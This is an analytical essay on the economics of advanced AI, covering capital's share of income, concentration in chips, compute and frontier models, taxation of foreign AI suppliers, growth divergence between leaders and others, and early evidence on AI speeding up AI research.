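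In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the capital share approaches 100 percent whether tasks are easy or hard to substitute for one another. If they are hard to substitute, the tasks still done by people become more valuable, but machines take over tasks fast enough to outweigh this. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that the wage share collapses only on the assumption that AI can eventually do all jobs. The split of income between capital and labor therefore depends less on today's elasticity of substitution (σ) than on whether there will still be work that only people can do.

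### Work that customers want a person to do

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when each additional machine made workers scarcer and pushed up wages, but will probably be right once machines can replace workers. They argue that capital's share of income would then rise towards 100 percent. Ownership of capital is already much more unequal than income, and the richest owners would keep pulling ahead. Only a global progressive tax on capital, they argue, could then stop inequality from becoming extreme. In January 2026 they defined full automation as a state in which machines can make every good or service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Under this definition, people might still work and might earn a lot.

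Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, disputes the rise towards 100 percent. His *What will be scarce?* gives the example of Starbucks, which has been hiring more baristas per shop and rolling back automation. He thinks many jobs would survive because customers value having a person do them, such as a doctor who explains a diagnosis made by software. In one of his experiments, people bidding real money for an art print offered much more if a human had made it than if AI had. When he told them that 500 copies existed, their bids for the human print dropped sharply, while bids for the AI print did not change. The preference is real but seems to weaken with mass production. Imas says nobody has the data to tell how much of the economy it covers.

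In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell concedes a lot to this objection by assuming that machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. He writes a person's satisfaction as 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is what the person consumes from machines and L is what they consume from other people. But the supply of human work is limited, and each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. With one unit of human work per person, capital gets about 48 percent of spending when there are five units of machine goods and about 1 percent when there are ten.

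His answer is that the formula keeps the list of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend all additional income on singers. But people invented cars and telephones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American output. New products similarly cut the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales from over half in 1940 to under a fifth, although nobody else could sell exactly the same drink. Watching human performances also takes time, which people may prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment.

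These are analogies, and Trammell admits that people might keep paying to watch human athletes however good the alternatives become. His argument about contests is stronger here. Armies, lawyers and hackers are valuable partly because rivals have them too, so buyers may never have enough. A government that buys more military robots because its neighbour has done so will not spend the money on concerts instead when robots become cheap.

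Even if Imas is right, a high labour share may not prevent people from depending on the machines' owners. A price reflects the value of the last unit, not the harm from losing the entire supply. Water takes up a small part of a household's budget, but a city cannot do without it for a week. If machines produced nearly all food, electricity and medicine at very low prices, most income could go to singers and doctors while everyone still depended on the owners for these essentials.

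### How far the capital share could rise

Albrecht, an economist, accepts that making it easier to substitute machines for workers could raise the capital share of income, but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. If workers still earn something, their share would vanish only if the capital stock grew without limit. Investors buy another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate them for waiting. Albrecht assumes that AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year as better hardware appears, and that savers want a return of about 3 percent. Another machine must then earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If it would earn less than that, the capital stock stops growing, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

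Trammell and Patel also assume that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, but they expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than today's. In the interview, Patel said that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips existed, because improved models had made computing power more valuable. This suggests that progress need not make old hardware worthless, but one chip during a boom doesn't settle the matter. Albrecht objects mainly to the endpoint, and even a rise in the capital share from 40 to 80 percent would cut the workers' share by two thirds, which is enough for premise 2.

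Bottlenecks could slow the rise. Suppose AI instantly does nine of a job's ten equally long tasks for free. The worker can do the remaining task all day, so output rises tenfold but no further. Demand for such workers may even grow if lower prices attract enough customers. If one mistake can ruin the product, as a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a firm may refuse to automate even the nine tasks unless AI does them as reliably as a person. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the seal. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to be the bottleneck, because the cost of having AI do a task falls faster than the cost of verifying that it did the task properly.

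While such bottlenecks last, the people who can clear them will be well paid, but the bottlenecks may be temporary. Trammell pointed out that the O-ring model also works in reverse, because a human in the chain may become the weak part once AI is faster and more reliable than people. He thinks legal rules that keep people in certain jobs will fade for similar reasons. That is less certain, since lawmakers can keep an inefficient rule for as long as voters want it.

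### Which people own the capital

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of those shares, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Many poorer families own part of a house, but a modest house is of little use for running AI or building robots.

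The gap could then keep widening. People who save more or earn higher returns would get a growing share of the total, and wages would no longer help others catch up. Large investors can also buy into young companies before the public can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time of the essay. Great fortunes have usually broken up when heirs wasted them or foundations spent them, but longer lives and stricter trusts might prevent that. Trammell has since sounded less worried about public access to private companies, telling Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares before long.

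Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, questions whether ownership would matter. He argues that if machines can make everything, everyone can have everything, whoever owns the robots. He also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI obeying its owners under the property laws of 2025. Abundance would do much to relieve poverty but little to limit the owners' power, since people who receive everything from a few owners have reason not to offend them. Thompson's point about property is stronger, but new laws could favour the owners as easily as everyone else.

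Taxation is the usual way to spread such income, but Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would hurt the people it is meant to help. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they respond to a tax by investing less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. The easier it is for machines to replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks. Workers could still gain overall if they received the tax revenue, especially if wages had already become a small part of their income. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it worthwhile anyway. They also agree that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid discouraging saving, but it would not stop ownership from concentrating.

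### Which layer keeps the profit

None of this shows that AI companies would receive this income. The capital share includes the income of every landlord, factory owner and pension fund. If capital earns 35 percent of output everywhere, the profits of the Magnificent Seven are only about 1.5 percent of the world's capital income.

Suppose a firm pays $100 to have a contract checked, and an AI model can do the work with $10 of computing. If only one supplier has such a model, it can charge nearly $100 and keep almost $90. If two suppliers have equally good models, each can win customers by charging less, and the price falls towards $10. The firm then keeps the $90, unless competition forces it to pass the saving on to its own customers. If computing power is scarce, rival suppliers will bid up its price, and much of the gain will go to whoever owns the chips.

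Imas compares the two outcomes to electricity and social media. A power company may have a local monopoly and sell something everyone needs, but most of the benefit of electricity has gone to those who use it. Social media platforms kept much more of the gain. He thinks the outcome depends a lot on open-weight models. If they stay six to nine months behind the frontier, everyone will soon have models nearly as good as the leaders', and the leaders will find it hard to charge much for models older than that.

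Trammell and Patel note that the owners of things that complement a new technology have usually profited more than its developers. Railways, for example, benefited the people who bought and sold the goods they carried more than they benefited rail engineers and railway owners. AI may be an exception in one respect. An AI company whose model does legal work could compete with the law firms that buy it, whereas a power company cannot use its electricity to become a law firm. Whether competing with customers is profitable depends on how far ahead the AI company is.

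Chips and data centres look like the best assets to own as long as they are scarce, as the H100's rental price suggests. But high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, and Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has nonetheless fallen. AI would have to keep creating new uses for computing to reverse this.

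Owners of energy and land might do well eventually, once machines can make everything except more land. Today, natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so space for data centres and solar panels is not yet the main constraint. Perhaps the most likely result is that profits move between layers as shortages come and go. That would benefit owners in general but give no AI company a secure claim on most of the profits.

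### Countries that own little AI

Competition between suppliers would also help countries with no AI industry, because they would get the technology cheaply. But these countries could lose the market for what they now sell. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, mainly by importing machines and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel, following Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect this faster growth to end when machines can replace labour. Investors would have no reason to seek out cheap workers, and countries' relative incomes would depend on how much capital each had at the start. Rich countries might also make goods at home that they now import.

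Suppose a country sells $10 billion of clothing and call-centre work abroad each year and uses the money to buy fuel, medicine and AI services. If automation halves those sales, the country must import less, export something else or sell assets to foreigners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives an extreme version, in which the foreign owner of the AI reinvests its income locally until it has bought the country's whole capital stock. This happens because the model has no foreign trade, which leaves the owner no other use for the money. If the country could pay in exports, the owner would end up with less of the capital stock, but nobody yet has a good estimate of how much less. Natural resources would reduce the loss for some countries, such as the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres to use cheap energy. They would help less in countries such as South Africa,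 where foreigners own about half of the natural resources.

Trammell advises such countries to buy shares in the AI economy early, through a sovereign wealth fund or by helping citizens to invest. If returns become very high, even small savings will grow large. He and Patel also expect investors that can save patiently and indefinitely to do best in the long run, and a national fund can do both. But the poorest countries have the least to invest and would have to guess which companies will do well. Imas thinks a broad index of shares would be enough if AI's gains spread across the economy, as electricity's did, but not if a few private companies keep them. Retraining might help too, and Nigeria's rapid adoption of mobile banking is evidence that poor countries can sometimes skip a stage of development. Patel is sceptical of retraining, since many countries are poor partly because their schools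 are bad.

### Taxing foreign suppliers

A country can also try to tax foreign owners' income, but capital can leave more easily than people can. If investors earn 5 percent a year and put all of it into a lower-tax country, they need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the higher-tax one. If they earn 100 percent, they need a year at most. Robot factories would also not need a skilled local workforce, so investors could build them almost anywhere.

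Governments have tried to limit tax competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If a group pays less than that in some country, its home country can collect the difference through a top-up tax, and other countries can do so if the home country does not. But in January 2026 members of the tax forum run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from both top-up taxes, because the United States has minimum taxes of its own. Other countries can still apply the 15 percent minimum to profits that an American company reports on their territory.

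That does little for a country that only buys AI. A supplier can serve Kenyan customers from data centres elsewhere and report no profit in Kenya. Another part of the 2021 agreement would have let countries tax some of the largest companies' profits according to where the customers are, but it has not come into force.

Digital services taxes avoid the problem by taxing revenue from local users. At the start of 2026 Britain charged 2 percent, and France, Italy and Spain charged 3 percent, mainly on online advertising, marketplaces and social media. Legislators designed these taxes before chatbots became popular, so many AI subscriptions probably fall outside them. Even a tax that covered AI would raise little at these rates. A country that spent $1 billion a year on foreign AI would collect $30 million at 3 percent, and if suppliers competed closely on price, local customers would pay most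 of it. A supplier with a near-monopoly has more profit to tax, but its host state may defend it. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

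## How concentrated the supply of advanced AI is

Premise 3 is that advanced AI has few suppliers and that this will last. Market shares show whether there are few suppliers now. Whether this lasts depends on how much it costs to enter the market and how quickly rivals catch up with a leader. Concentration varies widely along the AI supply chain. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while at least five compete to build the best model.

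### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten suppliers scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, are an example. According to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), TSMC had 71 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and Samsung had 6.8 percent. China's SMIC came third, and its revenue of $2.38 billion implies a share of about 5.1 percent. TSMC therefore contributes 71² = 5,041 points to the index, Samsung 46 and SMIC 26. Smaller companies shared the remaining 17 percent, and because none was bigger than SMIC, they add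 at most 87 points. The index is therefore between 5,113 and 5,200, with nearly all of it coming from TSMC.

The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses a wider definition that includes companies that manufacture chips they design themselves. He expects TSMC to have 44 percent of that market in 2026, which would contribute only 1,936 points. Neither figure is TSMC's share of AI chips, because both include chips for phones and laptops.

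A bigger weakness here is that the index does not measure how easily customers could replace a supplier. A company with 70 percent of a market may have little power if its customers could switch within a week, and a small supplier can be irreplaceable. Finding chokepoints requires working out what customers would do if a supplier stopped serving them.

### Machines, memory and chips

ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. Rallies' *ASML's Q4 Bookings Double Estimates*, an investment note, puts the price of its top machines at €320 million to €400 million and its share of all lithography at roughly 90 percent. ASML in turn has only one supplier of optics, the German company Carl Zeiss, and a second source for such components is not economically feasible, according to ASML's annual report. By the end of 2025 ASML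 had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion, much of it to expand Zeiss's factories, according to an analysis on longform.social. Zeiss's capacity limits how many extreme ultraviolet machines ASML can build, even though Zeiss would hardly register in any index of the AI industry.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing TrendForce data, reports that TSMC's share of the foundry market kept growing and reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research estimated it at 73 percent a quarter earlier. Intel and Samsung can also make very advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both released devices of the newest generation, called 2 nanometres, in the first quarter, at least one quarter before TSMC. Intel's was a laptop processor and Samsung's was for phones, so neither shows that these companies could replace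 TSMC for AI. They would also need spare capacity, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes continued shortages in the advanced processes that AI chips use. A customer leaving TSMC would have to redesign its chip for another factory and then wait for space there.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Even if the three had equal shares, the index would be 3,333. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) includes this memory among the things that the AI boom has made scarce.

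Nvidia is the largest designer of accelerators, the processors that do the calculations for AI, but it has substantial competition. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the computing capacity of Google's own chips, called TPUs, at the equivalent of almost 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a fifth of the world total of some 20 million at the end of 2025. Nvidia's share must be below the remaining 80 percent or so, since Amazon, AMD and Huawei also supply chips. Since American export controls tightened, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new capacity in China, at least on paper. But buying from one of Nvidia's competitors often still means depending on TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google's chip partner Broadcom.

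### Clouds and models

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 25 percent and Meta about 10 percent. If the other three split the remaining 36 percent equally, the five contribute about 1,160 points to the index, and smaller owners probably add little. The American guidelines classify a market at that level as only moderately concentrated.

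The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Compute used | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
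| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

No developer is far ahead of the others, and the estimates are uncertain enough that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been the largest. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

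OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that customers can have a choice of several models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. A government that bought both Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to spread its risk might find both running on Google's chips.

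### Concentration by country

The usual figure for concentration by country is that the United States and China have 90 percent of the compute for frontier AI. It appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the web page of an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched in April 2026. The figure did not come from the index, which counts government-backed projects outside those two countries and does not measure computing power, according to the methodology in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026).

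Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of large AI chip clusters in May of that year and China had 15 percent, which together make about 90 percent. The estimate came from its *GPU Clusters* dataset, which covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. Epoch AI believed the distribution was broadly representative but has since retired the dataset. The shares are also based on where the clusters are located, and a cluster in Texas may serve customers in Brazil. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the same American share for the same month, and Woodward and Rogoyski take the 90 percent from CNAS, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

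At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and their share had been falling. This excludes chips smuggled into China and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably makes little difference, since one estimate for 2024 was a little over 100,000 chips, which would add about half a percentage point. These newer data do not show where American companies keep their chips, so they cannot be used to update the older 90 percent figure. Still, the gap between the United States and China is probably wider than that figure suggests.

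The index gives very different results depending on who counts as a single supplier.

| What is counted | Shares | Index from these shares alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML 100 percent | 10,000 |
| Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5 percent | 5,256 |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | Google 25, Meta 10, three others about 12 each | about 1,160 |
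| The same chips, with the five American companies as one owner | 71 percent | 5,041 |
| AI clusters by country, May 2025 | United States 75, China 15 | 5,850 |

Google and Amazon compete for customers, but the American government can give orders to both. A customer comparing prices can treat the five companies as independent suppliers, but a foreign government that has quarrelled with Washington may not be able to. Compute is therefore moderately concentrated among companies and very concentrated among host states, so premise 3 is better supported for the conclusion about states than for the one about companies.

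No third country is close. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), governments in 67 countries had backed 184 AI projects by mid-2026, but the models they trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. National data centres also still depend on American hardware, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index. The strongest exception to American control is further up the supply chain, where American developers cannot do without companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

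### What favours a few suppliers

Developing a frontier model costs about the same however many people use it. Suppose development costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $50. With 100 million customers, one supplier has an average cost of $150 per customer. Two suppliers that split the market have an average cost of $250 each, so either could drive out the other by winning enough of the market. With a billion customers, the averages fall to $60 and $70, so a second supplier can survive much more easily. Whether several suppliers can survive therefore depends on how fast development costs grow compared with the market.

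Spending on advanced AI and revenue from it have both grown very fast. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained $7 billion of hardware, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading systems had doubled every year. Over the same period, companies greatly increased their share of AI supercomputing, while the shares of governments and universities fell. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, or 2 percent of the country's output. Few others could raise that much. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

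When chips are scarce, even buyers with enough money may be unable to get them. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and large developers have been signing contracts for capacity years in advance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had been quadrupling every year while the world's total roughly tripled. If two companies started with 20 percent and their combined capacity quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

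Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, and the trend probably cannot continue that long. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leaders use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production, and keeping their present pace would then require investment to more than double every year. So the leaders' share of compute could become very large around the time their models start to improve more slowly, which might make it easier for smaller developers to catch up.

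Developers can also use their best models to help build the next ones. A company with a better model than its rivals might therefore improve its models faster, although it is uncertain whether such a lead compounds. The advantage is greater if outsiders cannot use the model. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after an American export directive, and developers sometimes restrict a model themselves because hackers could misuse it. When access is restricted, customers may have fewer suppliers than there are companies able to build a frontier model, and comparing published models is a less reliable way to judge who is ahead.

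### How quickly rivals catch up

Leads at the frontier have been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Stanford University's AI Index reports that American and Chinese models have also traded the lead several times since early 2025, and according to MeriTalk, the top American model was only 2.7 percent ahead by March 2026. The comparison relies on Arena scores, which measure how language models perform relative to one another (Rogelberg, 2026). People produce these scores by choosing between the answers of two unnamed models, so the scores are better evidence of how well models handle everyday questions than difficult technical work.

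The lead in advanced AI can change often even when only a few companies supply it. If three companies overtake one another every few weeks, none can charge much more than the others for long, and a customer who loses access to the leader can get something nearly as good from another. Frequent changes of lead are therefore good evidence against a lasting monopoly but weak evidence against a lasting oligopoly.

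Open-weight models could widen the market much further, because anyone with enough chips can offer them. In May 2026 the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models, less than the six to nine months in Imas's argument about who profits from AI. But if progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays at four months.

The lag also varies by task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed to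 run any code the attacker chose, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the strongest closed models.

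Kimi K3 was well behind on the network and had no success with the hardest part of the browser test, only months after a Chinese model had come within 2.7 percent of the best American one in general comparisons. A customer who wants letters translated may lose very little by choosing an open-weight model, but an agency testing the security of a power grid could lose a great deal. The browser result is uncertain because it comes from a single set of tasks. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to see their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For some uses, the gap between the models as customers get them may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

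Chinese developers have managed this with little compute, which suggests that followers can economise. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, not to the final training of models. A follower can avoid many of those experiments by learning from published papers or the leader's products which ideas worked. AI chips have also become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so computing that costs $1 billion today should cost about $590 million in two years, unless shortages keep prices up. Better training methods further reduce the cost of matching an old model. The cost of reaching last year's frontier therefore falls, even though the cost of being at the frontier rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

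Open-weight models still need chips to run on, most likely ones made by TSMC on ASML's machines. If each of Kimi K3's parameters takes one byte, storing them would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and running the model would take more.

### A forecast of market structure

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra wrote *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) when several developers were already competing fiercely, but they expected economies of scale and scope to make the market more concentrated. The cost per customer falls as a developer serves more customers, and serving many uses with one general model costs less than building a separate model for each. Their two main worries were tipping and vertical integration. If the market tips, a leader gains so many users and so much revenue that rivals can no longer afford to keep up. If companies integrate vertically, the owner of a cloud or distribution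 channel can favour its own model over those of competitors that depend on its services.

A Google employee's memo, leaked in 2023, made the opposite forecast, that no AI company had a "moat" to keep competitors out. So far the market for models has behaved more as the memo predicted. It has not tipped toward one or two companies, and Kimi K3 and the repeated changes of lead suggest that it is not about to. A likely reason is that strong demand has raised revenue fast enough for several companies to pay fixed costs that only one or two could have paid in a smaller market, while investors have covered the losses. That could change if sales slowed while the cost of the next model kept rising.

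Korinek and Vipra's analysis fits the ownership of compute better. The five largest owners increased their share by eight percentage points in less than two years, and the two leading independent developers depend on them for most of their chips. Integration has not yet shut competitors out, though. Google and xAI both sell models that compete with Anthropic's, yet Google rents chips to Anthropic and xAI has rented it an entire data centre. Both therefore earn money from a rival's success. They would have less reason to rent out chips if they expected to win the market for models themselves, or if they needed all the chips for their own models.

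## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

Premise 4 is that a lead in AI can grow until the leader outweighs everyone else put together. Nobody has such a lead now, since several developers are at the frontier and overtake one another every few weeks. People who defend the premise have in mind a later stage, when AI can do research and run factories, and a small lead in technology might become a large difference in growth rates.

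### What a lasting difference in growth implies

If the leader's output grows at a rate g each year and everyone else's at a rate h, the ratio between the two changes every year by a factor of

(1 + g) ÷ (1 + h)

A country with a quarter of world output produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If its output grows by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world's by 3 percent, that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The ratio triples in just under five years, at which point the country's output equals everyone else's. It reaches 99, or 99 percent of world output, about 25 years from the start.

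| Leader | Starting share | Its growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to equal the rest | Years to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 25 percent | 30 percent | 3 percent | 5 | 25 |
| Country | 25 percent | 6 percent | 3 percent | 38 | 198 |
| Company | 0.2 percent | 100 percent | 3 percent | 9 | 16 |

The company starts more than a hundred times smaller than the country, but doubling every year makes up for that within a decade.

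These figures assume that the difference in growth lasts, but no large economy has grown by 30 percent a year for a decade. They also depend heavily on the growth rate elsewhere. If other countries adopted the leader's technology and grew by 20 percent a year, the country in the first row would need about 14 years to equal their combined output and 71 years to reach 99 percent of world output.

### Why growth might accelerate

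Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason to expect lasting differences between countries. In recent history, countries have roughly doubled their output every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. An economy today can invest in more machines but not directly in more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got bigger.

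In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, which gives

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Take two economies, one twice the size of the other, that start out growing at 4 and 2 percent a year. After 20 years the larger has grown fivefold and the smaller by two thirds, so the larger is now six times as big. After 24 years it is 26 times as big. After 25 years the formula makes its output infinite, so the formula cannot hold for long. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth by much.

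Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how fast the physical part of this process could go. They expect it to begin after AI has automated mental work and to move more slowly than that automation, because a developer can run millions of copies of a trained model at once but would need years to build millions of robots. In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. They guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold, by doubling what each worker does, tripling the efficiency of firms and moving redundant office staff into manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots and factories. In the final stage, very small machines do the building.

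For the second stage, the important number is how long robots and their factories take to double. American manufacturers added about half as much value in 2022 as their buildings and equipment were worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might shorten this. Another method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six average labourers, each paid $40,000 a year, would take five months, but building new factories quickly would add a lot to the cost. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year, or perhaps a few years, whereas the world's stock of industrial robots last doubled in six years. Damon Binder, interviewed by Forethought in 2026, also arrived at roughly annual doubling, using tables of what each industry buys from the others and assuming free labour.

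Experience would then make robots cheaper. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If the number of robots first doubles in a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, there would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. If the first doubling takes three years, the same increase would take almost 16 years. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies and rats reproduce that fast. That is weak evidence about factories, which have to make far more kinds of things than an animal does. They admit that a single type of equipment could hold back the rest if it stayed expensive.

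### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Robots that build robots are still hypothetical, but researchers have begun to measure how far AI speeds up the development of AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

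return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each term gives the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. Efficiency here means how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher on the index, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Claude Opus 4.7, would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent.

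The real productivity gain has probably been smaller than the threshold requires. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since said in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

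The threshold is as uncertain as the numbers behind it. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the tenfold figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent. But inputs may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

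Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared AI with human researchers in deciding what to do next in a project. The AI did better 64 percent of the time in April, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but spending is an input and does not measure progress.

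METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each further percentage point. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised code and up to $10,000 to spend, enough to buy about four points at the human rate. According to The Decoder, agents had so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several observers think AI is finding only the easiest improvements.

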